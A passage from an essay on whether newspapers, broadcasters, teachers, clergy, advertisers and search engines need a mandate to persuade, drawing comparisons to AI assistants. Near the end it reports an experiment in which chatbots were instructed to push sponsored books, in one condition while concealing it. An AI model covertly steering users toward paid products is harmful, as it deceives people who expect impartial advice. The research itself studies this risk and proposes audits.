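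The FCC dropped the fairness doctrine in 1987, saying that it discouraged broadcasters from speaking, an objection the Supreme Court had earlier called speculative. In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the Court refused to apply its reasoning about broadcasting to the internet, which had no scarce frequencies and no comparable history of regulation. An AI company, which needs no frequency either, could cite that decision if the government ordered its assistant to give both sides.

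### British impartiality and limits on ownership

The First Amendment can't fully explain why newspapers and broadcasters are treated differently, because Britain, which has no such amendment, also treats them differently. The Spectator's *Press Inquest* (1947), a review of the Hutchins report, noted that the freedom of the press in Britain is only a tradition. Parliament could legally require newspapers to be impartial, but it has left them free to take sides. The code of practice that most national papers accept lets them campaign as long as they distinguish comment from fact.

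British broadcasters have much less freedom than newspapers. Under the Communications Act 2003, licensed television and radio services must report news with due impartiality, and the companies that provide them may not use them to express their own opinions on political controversies. A licensed news channel could not have endorsed Labour in 2024, as The Sun did. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a broadcaster that breaks the rules or, in serious cases, revoke its licence. Due impartiality does not require equal time for every view, and a presenter may argue for one side outside news bulletins if the programme adequately represents others.

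Scarcity no longer explains this duty well, since British viewers can choose from hundreds of channels. A better justification is that people of all parties benefit from having some news sources that don't campaign, especially when the newspapers do. This is a reason to regulate some sources and leave others alone, but it doesn't show why broadcasters should be the regulated ones. The reason seems to be mostly historical. Broadcasters needed licences from the start, so governments could attach conditions to them. Imposing the same conditions on newspapers would mean bringing back the press licensing that Britain abolished in the seventeenth century.

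Limits on media ownership aim to prevent concentration. In Britain, a company with at least 20% of the national newspaper market may not hold more than a 20% stake in a licensee of Channel 3, the network that includes ITV. Ministers can also intervene in a media merger to protect the range of independent owners. American limits have weakened. In 1975 the FCC prohibited new combinations of a daily newspaper and a broadcaster in the same local market, but it repealed the rule in 2017, and the Supreme Court allowed the repeal in 2021. Another rule prevents one company from owning television stations that together reach more than 39% of American households. Congress set that figure in 2004, and in 2025 the FCC invited new comments on whether to change it.

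Ownership limits come closer to answering Baldwin's second complaint than the fairness doctrine, which restricted only how broadcasters used their power, because they restrict who may hold it. But they don't require anyone to show a mandate, and a publisher below the limit can still campaign for any party it likes.

Reach alone, by contrast, has created few obligations. A single Pennsylvania radio station had to give Cook airtime, while the much better-known Miami Herald owed Tornillo nothing. Baldwin's opponents had millions of readers, and their successors still have no duty to be impartial. Critics who say AI developers need authorisation because they reach so many people are therefore asking for more than either country has required of its largest newspapers.

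### How much the press persuades

Newspapers might escape demands for legitimacy because they don't change many votes. This is hard to test because conservatives tend to choose conservative news, and a simple comparison of audiences would make that choice look like persuasion. Two studies avoid this problem by using changes the audience did not control.

Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, studied how the arrival of a conservative television channel affected voting. Fox News launched in October 1996, and by November 2000 cable companies had introduced it in about 20% of American towns. Which towns got the channel seemed largely a matter of chance once the researchers accounted for differences between the towns and their cable systems. Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and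 2000 where Fox News was available.

This is a small effect on a town, but only some residents watched the channel. The researchers estimated that Fox News convinced 3% to 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measured the audience. If the audience was small, Fox News must have persuaded a larger share of it to produce the same change in the town's vote. Even the small overall effect could matter in a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

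*Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift to Document the Persuasive Power of the News Media* (Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz, 2009) studies the British general election of 1997. Several newspapers, including The Sun, switched their support to Labour before the vote. The study compares readers of these newspapers with similar people who did not read them, using survey data that followed the same people over several years. Ladd and Lenz estimated that the newspapers persuaded between about 10% and 25% of their readers to vote Labour, depending on the statistical method.

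The comparison with non-readers helps show whether Murdoch leads voters or follows them. The whole country was moving towards Labour, but readers of the switching papers moved further than similar non-readers. Murdoch may have foreseen Labour's win and still added to its vote. The study can't rule out differences between the groups that the survey did not measure, and it doesn't show that the papers decided the election, which Labour won with a majority of 179 seats.

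The Sun persuaded at least a tenth of its readers in 1997 without needing authorisation, so the press's freedom does not depend on its being harmless.

Both studies, however, estimate effects on people who had chosen the outlet. Residents chose whether to watch Fox News, although cable companies decided which towns received it. Readers of The Sun had chosen the paper, though not for its support of Labour, and they could see that it had changed sides and could buy another paper the next day. The excuses that Scanlon and Rawls offer depend on this ability to judge a source and leave it. The figures don't measure how far a source moves people who can't avoid it or don't know that it favours a side, which limits how far they apply to other persuaders.

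## Teachers, textbook authors and clergy

Readers who disliked The Sun's switch to Labour could buy another paper, but pupils can't choose what their school teaches, and the law usually requires them to have an education. They are a captive audience, meaning they cannot reasonably avoid the message. They are also young, so they may not notice when a textbook takes sides. Clergy also teach people what to believe and value, often with more certainty than schoolteachers do, but hardly anyone asks who authorised them to do so.

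The content of the message doesn't explain this difference. A historian can sell a one-sided history of the American Civil War in any bookshop that will stock it, but if her publisher wants Texas to approve the same book for schools, elected officials will vote on it.

### Who decides what pupils learn

Texas voters elect the 15 members of the State Board of Education, each from a separate district. The board sets standards for what pupils should learn in each subject and grade. Publishers submit materials, and reviewers check them against the standards and for factual errors. The public can comment, and the board votes to approve or reject each product. Local school districts may buy materials that the board hasn't approved, but a 2023 law gives them extra money for approved ones. In November 2024 the board voted 8 to 7 to approve a reading course, written for the state, that includes Bible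 stories. Parents who object to the course can find out how their member voted and vote for someone else.

This procedure gives textbook authors a good answer when someone asks who authorised them. It doesn't guarantee good textbooks, and an elected majority could approve a history biased in its own favour.

In *Democratic Education* (1987), the political philosopher Amy Gutmann tries to establish who may direct education and what limits they face. She rejects giving full authority to a state that knows what a good life is, to parents, or to professional educators who keep children's options open. Citizens disagree about the good life, and even a state that was right about it would not be entitled to override parents who reject its view. Parents might keep their children from learning about other ways of life. Educators cannot be neutral about values, and citizens have a fair claim to pass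 on some of their own.

Gutmann concludes that parents, citizens and educators should share authority over education, within two limits. Nobody may exclude a child from an adequate education or use schools to stifle rational deliberation about competing ways of life. These limits bind majorities too, because a democracy needs future citizens who can deliberate. On this view, Texas voters may elect a board that favours more teaching about the Bible, but the elected board may not prevent pupils from questioning Christianity.

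### What a teacher may teach as true

In "What Should We Teach as Controversial?" (2008), the philosopher of education Michael Hand defends a criterion from the philosopher Robert Dearden for when teachers should present several views on a question without endorsing any. They should do so if people can hold opposing views on it without going against reason. If evidence and argument settle the question, teachers should try to persuade pupils of the answer, even if many people reject it. Hand's reason is that education should help pupils think rationally, and a teacher who presents a settled question as open misleads them about the evidence.

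Hand's criterion sets a standard but doesn't specify who should apply it. He has argued, for instance, that because the arguments against homosexuality fail, schools should teach that it is not morally wrong. Many religious parents disagree, and even if Hand is right about the arguments, they can still ask why a school board should settle the matter for their children.

Under English law, schools must forbid the promotion of partisan political views in teaching (Education Act 1996, section 406, *Political indoctrination*). When political issues come up, section 407 requires schools to take reasonably practicable steps to offer pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views.

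A view can be partisan and still rest on good evidence. In 2007 a school governor went to court because the government had sent schools Al Gore's climate change film, *An Inconvenient Truth*. The government had also sent four short films and a reference to online guidance, according to New Law Journal. The judge accepted that the film's account of climate change was broadly accurate, but found that the film was political and contained errors. He let schools show it with revised guidance for teachers. The government could therefore use a one-sided source as long as teachers helped pupils assess it. Dworkin's and Scanlon's excuses for private persuasion depend on the same condition.

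### How much textbooks persuade

Rules about textbooks would matter less if pupils forgot or ignored what they read. A school curriculum reform in China allowed economists to test whether they do. The government explicitly intended the new curriculum to shape young people's ideology, and provinces introduced it in different years between 2004 and 2010. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used the differences in timing to estimate its effect on political attitudes.

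In an earlier draft, Cantoni and colleagues describe their survey of 2,000 students at Peking University, who had studied either the old curriculum or the new one, depending on their province and the year they started secondary school. They compared how attitudes changed from one year group to the next in provinces that had introduced the new curriculum and in provinces that had not. This accounts for political differences that may have already existed between provinces, and for differences between younger and older students that may have existed everywhere. If attitudes would otherwise have followed similar trends across provinces, any extra change where the new curriculum was introduced is the effect of the curriculum.

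The reform often moved attitudes in the direction the government wanted. Cantoni and colleagues found that students who had studied the new curriculum trusted government officials more, had a more positive view of how China is governed, were more sceptical of free markets, and had different views on political participation and democracy in China. The evidence on whether the curriculum changed their behaviour was mixed. Students at an elite university may also respond differently from other young people, perhaps because they studied harder for entrance exams that the government had changed along with the textbooks.

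The students could not have avoided the new curriculum by choosing another textbook, so the study provides some of the evidence missing from the research on Fox News and The Sun, which measured persuasion among people who had chosen the source. It shows that a government can use compulsory lessons to change what educated young people think of it, which is a good reason to ask who controls the lessons. It doesn't show that captive audiences are easier to persuade, because it has no comparison group of students who chose their own textbooks.

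### Parents who want their children to leave the room

One response to this power is to let families avoid some lessons. Montgomery County, Maryland, added storybooks with LGBTQ+ characters to English lessons for children up to fifth grade. Its schools at first notified parents and let them withdraw their children, but the district ended this policy before the 2023–24 school year and later said it had become too burdensome, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Bolsters Religious Rights in LGBTQ Book Case*. Muslim, Roman Catholic and other Christian parents sued. An appeals court ruled against them, saying they would need to prove that the schools were coercing them or their children into changing their religious views or practices.

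The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, by 6 votes to 3, in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). It held that the parents were likely to win and were entitled to a preliminary injunction, as Bomboy (2025) explains in *Supreme Court rules parents can opt out children from LGBTQ storybooks*. The Court objected to the books in combination with the district's refusal to notify parents or allow opt-outs, according to Chalkbeat's *Maryland district must let parents opt kids out of lessons* (2025). It rejected the district's argument that unhappy parents could use private schools or teach their children at home, reasoning that the law compels parents to educate their children and that many cannot afford an alternative. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that exposing children to ideas their parents reject does not in itself burden the parents' religion.

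The district may still choose the books and teach from them. Uddin (2025), in *Mahmoud v. Taylor, pluralism, and public education*, therefore reads the decision as a response to compulsory moral instruction of young children, not as permission to remove LGBTQ+ people from the curriculum. The ruling lets some families opt their children out, but it doesn't settle whether the board had the right to choose the books.

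The district had also made opting out harder than necessary. In a separate opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out that it had spread the storybooks through everyday lessons instead of teaching them in separate units (Howe, 2025, *Court allows parents to opt their children out of school lessons*). He thought the district could not then cite the resulting disruption as a reason to refuse opt-outs.

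Opt-outs are a partial remedy. The decision rests on religious freedom, so it does little for parents with secular objections. It also protects the parents' choice more than the child's judgment. A child whose parents withdraw her from every lesson they dislike may hear only their side, which is why Gutmann refuses to give parents full authority.

### Why clergy need no mandate

John Locke gave a classic explanation of church authority in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689). He describes a church as a voluntary society that people join because they believe its worship is acceptable to God. He argues that nobody is born a member, since otherwise people would inherit their religion as they inherit land. Someone who stops believing may leave as freely as he joined. A church can therefore make its own rules and expel members who break them, but it may not use force or take their property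 or civil rights.

On this account, members authorise the clergy by joining and staying. Rawls's defence of churches also depends on members' freedom to leave, which Locke's ban on civil penalties helps protect.

Church members' consent covers the church's own affairs, but it doesn't obviously cover elections, because a bishop who tells Catholics how to vote also affects Protestants who never accepted his authority. Dworkin's argument excuses editors in the same position, but not a bishop who relies on fear of damnation instead of reasons.

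### Undue spiritual influence

English law lets clergy endorse candidates but limits how they may do it. In *Erlam v Rahman* (2015), the High Court considered the re-election of Lutfur Rahman as mayor of the London borough of Tower Hamlets in May 2014. Six days before the vote, a newspaper with a circulation of about 20,000 published a letter in Bengali from 101 imams and other Muslim leaders and scholars, urging residents to support him. Four voters challenged the result, arguing in part that the letter was undue spiritual influence, an offence that nineteenth-century courts had applied to Catholic priests in Ireland.

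An Irish judge explained the rule in 1870. A priest may advise and plead with voters, tell them which candidate he thinks morally better, and use all the influence his reputation gives him. He may not threaten to withhold the sacraments, call a vote for a particular candidate a sin, or promise rewards in the afterlife. In 1892 courts overturned two election results in County Meath after the local bishop told Catholics that no well-informed person could remain a Catholic and support the followers of the nationalist leader Charles Stewart Parnell.

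Richard Mawrey, the commissioner who tried the Tower Hamlets case, drew two principles from the Irish decisions. Clergy may argue for a candidate, but may not use their office to convince believers that voting for him is a religious duty. Courts should also consider the audience, because people used to obeying religious leaders may find it harder to resist them. He found that many of the borough's Bangladeshi voters were traditional and devout, that canvassers had told people it was their religious duty to vote for Rahman, and that the imams' letter was much like the bishop's. He ruled that the clerics had exercised undue influence and that Rahman was personally guilty of it.

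The comparison with the bishop is questionable. In the translation the court accepted, the letter praises the borough's progress in housing and education, condemns hostility to Muslims, and says that everyone is free to choose a candidate. It doesn't threaten anyone with punishment or exclusion from the faith. Mawrey inferred the religious duty largely from who had signed the letter, who would read it and how the campaign had used religion. His second principle is also awkward, because it could make the same letter lawful if addressed to secular professionals but unlawful if addressed to devout immigrants. A court can reasonably ask whether an audience is able to assess a message, but if it assumes that some adults can't, it risks treating them as less than equal citizens.

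The rest of the judgment did not depend on the finding on spiritual influence. Mawrey also found bribery, false statements about a rival and fraudulent voting, and he declared the election void. According to Goudie's *Local Government Election Court* (2017), judges later gave Rahman permission to challenge the spiritual influence finding, though success would not by itself have lifted his ban from office. Pearson's *Undue spiritual influence and the permissible interaction of religion and politics* objects that Parliament kept the offence in its 1883 form without adapting it to modern commitments to freedom of religion and expression.

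Parliament has since reworded the offence but kept it. The amended *Representation of the People Act 1983* covers causing a person spiritual injury or placing "undue spiritual pressure" on them. The older definition still applies to local elections in Scotland and Wales, as Law and Religion UK's *"Spiritual influence" and elections* (2024) explains. Neither version requires clergy to show a mandate before discussing politics.

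### The American rule on endorsements

American tax law appears stricter. Since 1954, the Johnson Amendment has required churches and other charities to stay out of campaigns for public office to be exempt from income tax. A minister may not endorse a candidate at an official church function, in a church publication or with the church's resources, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026).

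The rule binds secular charities equally, so it has little to do with spiritual authority. Its supporters rely on a 1983 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a similar limit on lobbying. The Court reasoned that Congress had only declined to subsidise charities' lobbying and had not stopped them from speaking. A church that gave up its exemption could endorse anyone it liked.

The rule's future is uncertain. Two Texas churches and two religious nonprofits sued in 2024, and in 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to a settlement that would have let the two churches endorse candidates to their congregations during services. A federal judge dismissed the case on March 31, 2026. He held that tax law barred him from approving the settlement and did not decide whether the rule violates free speech. The plaintiffs appealed, and in September the Justice Department told the appeals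 court that it largely agreed with them, according to Accounting Today's *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case* (2026). Pathway's *Regardless of legal indecision, few pastors want to endorse candidates in services* (2026) reports that the court had not ruled by mid-October. The Treasury plans new guidance for houses of worship, but the existing rule still applies to the election of November 3, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Religious Organizations and Political Activity* (2026).

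The IRS has seldom enforced the ban on churches endorsing candidates. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica found at least 20 violations by churches over two years, more than the agency had investigated in the previous decade, according to KETR's *Texas judge rejects push to let churches make political endorsements* (2026). Most pastors seem to have reasons other than the tax rule for not endorsing candidates. In September 2025, Lifeway Research asked 1,003 Protestant pastors what they would do if endorsements did not endanger their church's tax exemption. 5% planned to endorse candidates during services and 93% did not, according to Christianity Daily's *More Than 9 in 10 Protestant Pastors Reject Political Endorsements* (2026).

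### What separates teachers from clergy

Public teaching differs from preaching in that teachers hold public office, their pupils are immature, and attendance is compulsory. Public office helps explain why citizens without children should have a say, since schools spend their taxes and act in their name. But it isn't the whole explanation, because the English rules on political impartiality also bind independent schools (Lichten 2018, *Religion and politics*).

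Students' immaturity isn't enough to create a demand for public approval either. A seven-year-old is no better at judging arguments at Sunday school than at school on Monday, but few people think the Sunday school teacher needs public approval. The child's parents chose the church and can stop taking her there, so the teacher can cite their permission.

Compulsory schooling limits parents' choice as well as the child's. When neither the audience nor anyone entitled to choose for it can refuse a message, the persuader cannot appeal to consent and must get authority from another source, such as an elected board. People therefore demand legitimacy from teachers because pupils are a captive audience, and the demand is more urgent because children are less able to resist what they hear. The same reasoning would apply to an AI assistant that a school required its pupils to use.

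Faith schools are a difficult case because they combine a church's message with a school's audience. Lichten, who wants the law to treat religious and political views alike, notes that a political party could not run a school in England even if it paid all the costs, while religious groups run many. Parents who choose a faith school authorise its teaching much as they would by choosing a church. That defence fails for families with no other school within reach. Parents in England have a right to withdraw their children from religious education and worship, but this helps less if the school also teaches its faith in other lessons.

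## Advertisers

Parents who choose a church or a faith school arguably authorise its teaching, but hardly anyone chooses to see advertisements. If someone asked a soap company what gives it the right to try to change what people want, it would probably answer that its customers decide, because they buy what they like and a company that offers anything else goes out of business. On this account, advertisers only help people find what they already want, so they have little power to justify.

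### Do advertisers create the wants they serve?

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith attacked this account in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958). Economists usually justified producing more goods by pointing to people's wants. Galbraith argued that this justification fails if production creates those wants. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. It makes sense to find him the goods. But if he raised the demons himself, and each purchase stirs them to demand more, having fewer demons might help him more than having more goods.

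Galbraith thought that rich societies create wants in the process of satisfying them, which he called the dependence effect. When one person buys something, the neighbours start to want it too, and advertisers create desires on purpose. Hungry people want food without being told to, so he argued that if a company must spend heavily to make people want a new breakfast cereal, they can't want it very urgently.

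In the opening pages of a later edition of *The Affluent Society* (1998), Galbraith wrote that his view that producers shape consumers' wants conflicts with consumer sovereignty, the principle that consumers have the final authority over what an economy produces. A company that decides what people want can't claim legitimacy from its sales, just as a politician who could decide how people voted couldn't claim a mandate from the result.

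F. A. Hayek, also an economist, replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) that almost every want beyond food, shelter and sex comes from other people. Nobody would want to read Jane Austen if nobody had written novels, and schools deliberately teach children to enjoy literature, but that doesn't make a taste for Austen unimportant. This seems to refute Galbraith's claim that created wants can't be urgent, but it doesn't show that anyone is entitled to create them. A school that teaches Austen usually answers to some public authority for what it teaches.

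Hayek also denied that any one producer can determine what people want. Every producer tries to, but how far it succeeds depends on what the others do and on many other influences. Producers' "joint but uncoordinated efforts" are only one part of the environment that shapes people's tastes, and each consumer still chooses between rival offers. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine wants.

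This reply depends on competition. Suppose one company made every breakfast cereal and placed every advertisement for breakfast. Shoppers who disliked one brand could only switch to another from the same company, and no competitor would point out how much sugar the cereals contain. Hayek anticipated part of this problem and thought that even if each consumer heard from only one producer, the example of other consumers would soon offset the pressure. But their example works best if they have listened to different producers. If the same company has persuaded them all, their example will spread its message. People would still learn something from eating the cereal, so even this company could not fully determine what they want. Hayek would have much less reason to be confident, though.

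Competitors may also leave a message unanswered because they all share it. Car makers disagree about which car to buy, but none of them pays to tell people they can manage without one. According to Aylsworth's *Autonomy and Manipulation*, the philosopher Richard Lippke argues that advertising encourages people to accept a consumer lifestyle as a whole. The best answer to Lippke is that clergy, teachers and parents have long criticised materialism, and they reach many of the same people.

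### Advertising and autonomy

Advertisers might wrong people even if they can't determine what a whole society wants. Philosophers have asked whether advertisers violate the autonomy of individual consumers. Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and Behavior Control*, argues that they seldom do. His example is an advertisement for Grecian Formula 16, a hair dye, that makes him want to look young again. He counts a desire as a person's own if, on reflection, the person wants to have it and act on it. A kleptomaniac who wishes he didn't want to steal fails this test, but most people who buy hair dye pass, and many buy it again without regret.

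Arrington also denies that advertisers control people. He says that to control someone, a person must intend them to act in a certain way, succeed in causing them to do so, and intend to supply any necessary conditions that are missing. A brainwasher does this, but a teacher leaves the result partly to the pupils' own interests. Advertisers are more like teachers, because they rely on desires people already have, such as the desire for youth or adventure.

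Crisp, in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, replies that Arrington's standards are too low. He objects to advertisements that work through unconscious desires, for instance by linking a drink with sex or status. Most people strongly want not to be manipulated without their knowledge, so a want created in this way conflicts with something else they want. He does not object to an advertisement for a clothes sale that leads him to buy a jacket, since he still decides whether he likes it and can afford it. On control, Crisp imagines an evil genius who makes him dance a jig by exploiting a desire he already has. The genius has plainly manipulated him without supplying every condition for the dance.

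The evil genius is a good counterexample to Arrington's definition. But Crisp's conclusion that all persuasive advertising overrides autonomy is too strong, because people often know what an advertiser is doing. Someone who sees a perfume advertisement full of beautiful people on yachts can tell how it is meant to persuade them. Aylsworth suggests a better test of whether advertising overrides autonomy, based on whether the person accepts, or would accept, the process that produced the desire. A smoker might welcome advertisements that use his fears, rather than reasoning, to get him to quit.

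Arrington and Crisp discuss a report that a cinema in New Jersey increased its ice cream sales by flashing advertisements too briefly to notice. Such reports deserve suspicion. The market researcher James Vicary made the most famous claim of this kind in 1957, also about a New Jersey cinema, and later admitted that he had too little data to support it. If the technique did work, it would fail Aylsworth's test for most people. Authorisation would not make it acceptable, because an elected official who flashed hidden messages at cinema audiences would also be manipulating them. The natural remedy is to ban the technique.

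### What advertisers owe instead

The law mostly takes this approach. The U.S. Federal Trade Commission treats an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, even if the company didn't intend it to. Britain's advertising code requires advertisements to be obviously identifiable as advertisements, and British broadcasters may not carry advertisements that try to influence viewers without their knowledge. Sweden bans television advertising aimed at children under 12, who may not understand that someone is trying to sell them something.

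None of these rules requires a company to be balanced. The philosopher Tibor Machan defends this in an essay in Vaidya's *Advertising, Marketing, and the Consumer*. A merchant who sells a car tyre must not hide a defect that makes it unsafe, because then it isn't the product he claims to sell. But he needn't mention that a shop down the road charges less, just as a philosopher applying for a job needn't list the articles that journals rejected. Machan makes an exception for friends, parents and others with special obligations. His defence therefore covers someone the buyer knows is a seller, but not someone the buyer consults as an adviser.

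The label on an advertisement matters for the same reason. It meets O'Neill's condition that the source be known, so a reader who sees that a car maker paid for a page can discount the praise and look for an independent review.

The rules are looser for politics, where neither the Federal Trade Commission nor the British code polices the truth of what campaigns say about candidates. But Britain bans paid political advertising on television and radio, partly to stop wealthy groups from buying influence over elections. That aim is closer to a concern about who holds power, but the ban applies to everyone, with or without a mandate.

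Political advertisements may also do less than their cost suggests. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) pooled 59 experiments on 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign, with about 34,000 participants. Participants were randomly assigned to watch either campaign advertisements or an unrelated one, then answered questions about the candidates. On average, the campaign advertisements changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect on how people planned to vote was less than one percentage point and could have been due to chance. Effects were similarly small for attacks and positive messages, for supporters of different parties, and in battleground and other states.

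These results fit the idea that people discount a message from a known partisan, but they don't prove it. Most viewers already had firm opinions about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, which would have limited the effect of almost any message. The experiments also measured the effect of brief exposure, while a real campaign repeats its advertisements for months.

### Advertisements inside assistants

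When an assistant recommends a product, users may not know whether they are hearing from an adviser or a seller. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By October 21 it was offering them to advertisers in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that the ads appear only on the Free and Go plans, so users can avoid them by buying a more expensive plan. Microsoft has placed ads in its chatbot since 2023, while Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of them.

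OpenAI promises to label advertisements clearly and keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers. A spokesperson said that "people shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad", according to AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats*. But AdExchanger found that the label became harder to notice within a few months. Early advertisements appeared in a shaded box with "sponsored" prominently at the top, while the latest format has no box and only a discreet label to one side.

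OpenAI has also confirmed a test of advertisements that appear while users wait for a response (Schoon, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, 2026). In September it began testing agents sponsored by businesses, according to CNA, and it has said it is exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries*, 2026). None of this shows that advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers, but advertisements that resemble the conversation around them are harder for users to distinguish from it.

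### A chatbot that sells

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) shows what could happen if a company abandoned this separation. In the experiment, 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, expecting to receive it. The software randomly designated one in five of the books it displayed as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

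| What the reader used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

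Each reader's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The detection score is the average across readers.

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no clear difference to the share of readers who chose a sponsored book. Instructing the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled that share compared with the search page. The warning and labels reduced it by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant and was far too little to undo the persuasion. They may still have helped a little, because each estimate is uncertain by about five points either way, and the researchers ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants.

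The way the models persuaded people may explain why. They praised the sponsored books at length, described the others flatly, and added warnings about those others. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these warnings, although this is only a correlation. A "Sponsored" label on one book doesn't alert a reader that the flat descriptions of the other four are part of the sales pitch.

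The experiment also bears on the dispute between Arrington and Crisp. The researchers offered readers a dollar in place of their book, and readers the chatbot had tried to persuade were about as likely to keep the book as anyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept them fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion groups, but only by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points among people who had used the search page. Most readers who had kept their book still wanted it, as Arrington would expect, but a minority gave it up once they learned how they had come to choose it, as Crisp would expect. The stakes were low, however, because the books were cheap, popular titles and the sponsored ones were no worse on average than the rest. People might feel differently about a loan or a medicine.

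The models promoted books because the researchers told them to, so the results don't show that any company does this. They do suggest that OpenAI's promise to keep advertisements out of its answers matters more than its promise to label them. Users can't easily check the first promise, because a company can put sales instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Salvi and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to separate recommendations from commercial aims and let independent auditors inspect system prompts. To follow both rules, a company would have to stop selling to people who think they are getting advice, but it wouldn't have to show that it has any right to shape what people want.

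## Search engines

People who type a question into a search engine expect advice, much like the readers who asked a chatbot to recommend a book. Search companies label paid results, but they also choose the order of the rest, and users rarely notice if a page is missing.

Search engines were probably the first automated persuaders to face demands for legitimacy. In *Shaping the Web* (2000), Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum argued that search engines give prominence to some websites at the expense of others, sometimes by design, sometimes by accident. They considered this political because people were coming to depend on the web for information. They doubted that competition would solve the problem, since users can't easily tell what a search has left out. They wanted companies to disclose the rules behind their rankings.

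### How a ranking directs attention

A search company collects copies of web pages in advance and indexes their contents. When someone enters a query, its software finds pages in the index that seem to match, scores each one, and lists them from highest to lowest. The order matters because few people read far down the list, although they can open any page on it. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, cite a study in which the first three results received 62.3% of clicks and the first page of results received 88.6%.

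People have some reason to trust the top search results. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025) suggests that they learn this trust from simple factual searches. Someone who looks up the capital of Kentucky finds the right answer at the top, and may then expect the top results to be just as reliable when she asks which candidate is best.

To score pages, a company has to decide what makes one page better than another. Google's original method, PageRank, gave a page a high score if many other pages linked to it, and gave more weight to links from pages that had high scores themselves. The rule ignores a page's position on nuclear power, but in a search on that subject it would tend to favour established organisations over a new campaign group that few sites had linked to yet. Ranking pages by date, or by their authors' qualifications, would produce a different order. Each of these rules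 is defensible, and the query doesn't determine which one to use.

Google has sometimes encouraged people to overlook these choices. *So Who Edits Google?* (Alcala, 2014) quotes the company's statement that "our users trust our objectivity", and argues that ranking pages takes as much judgment as editing a good newspaper. Newspaper readers have had centuries to develop expectations about editors, but Google has no masthead, and the people who make its judgments are hidden. Users therefore know which company ranked the results but not what it was trying to favour, so Google only partly meets O'Neill's condition of a known source.

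### The search engine manipulation effect

In *America's Digital Shield* (2023), the psychologist Robert Epstein told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. His case relies heavily on experiments that he and Ronald Robertson published in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015). The experiments tested whether a biased ranking could change how undecided people vote, not whether Google's rankings were biased.

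The first three experiments took place in San Diego, with 102 participants in each. Epstein and Robertson used Australia's 2010 election so that participants, who knew almost nothing about it, would have no settled preference. Participants read short biographies of the candidates, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, and said how they would vote. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on a mock search engine called Kadoodle before voting again.

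Kadoodle showed everyone in an experiment the same 30 real web pages, six to a screen, and only the order differed. One group saw the pages that favoured Gillard first and those that favoured Abbott last. Another group saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. In the second and third experiments, the researchers disguised the bias by moving a page that supported the other candidate onto the first screen.

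The fourth experiment repeated the third online, with 2,100 people from all 50 American states. The fifth recruited 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 national election, and showed them rankings that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. Unlike the Americans, these voters knew the candidates well and were in the middle of a real campaign. Epstein and Robertson reported the following results.

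| Experiment | Participants | Vote manipulation power | Noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, bias undisguised | 102 | 48.4% | 25% |
| San Diego, opposing page in fourth place | 102 | 63.3% | 15% |
| San Diego, opposing page in third place | 102 | 36.7% | 0% |
| United States, online | 2,100 | 37.1% | 8.6% |
| India | 2,150 | 10.6% | 0.5% |

The last column covers only participants who saw a biased ranking. The researchers asked these participants whether anything about the rankings had bothered them, and counted those who mentioned bias. They acknowledge that the question was vague and probably missed some people who had noticed the bias.

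Vote manipulation power (VMP) is the percentage by which support for the favoured candidates grew in the groups that saw biased rankings. If x people in those groups supported the candidate their ranking favoured before they searched, and x′ people did so afterwards, then

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

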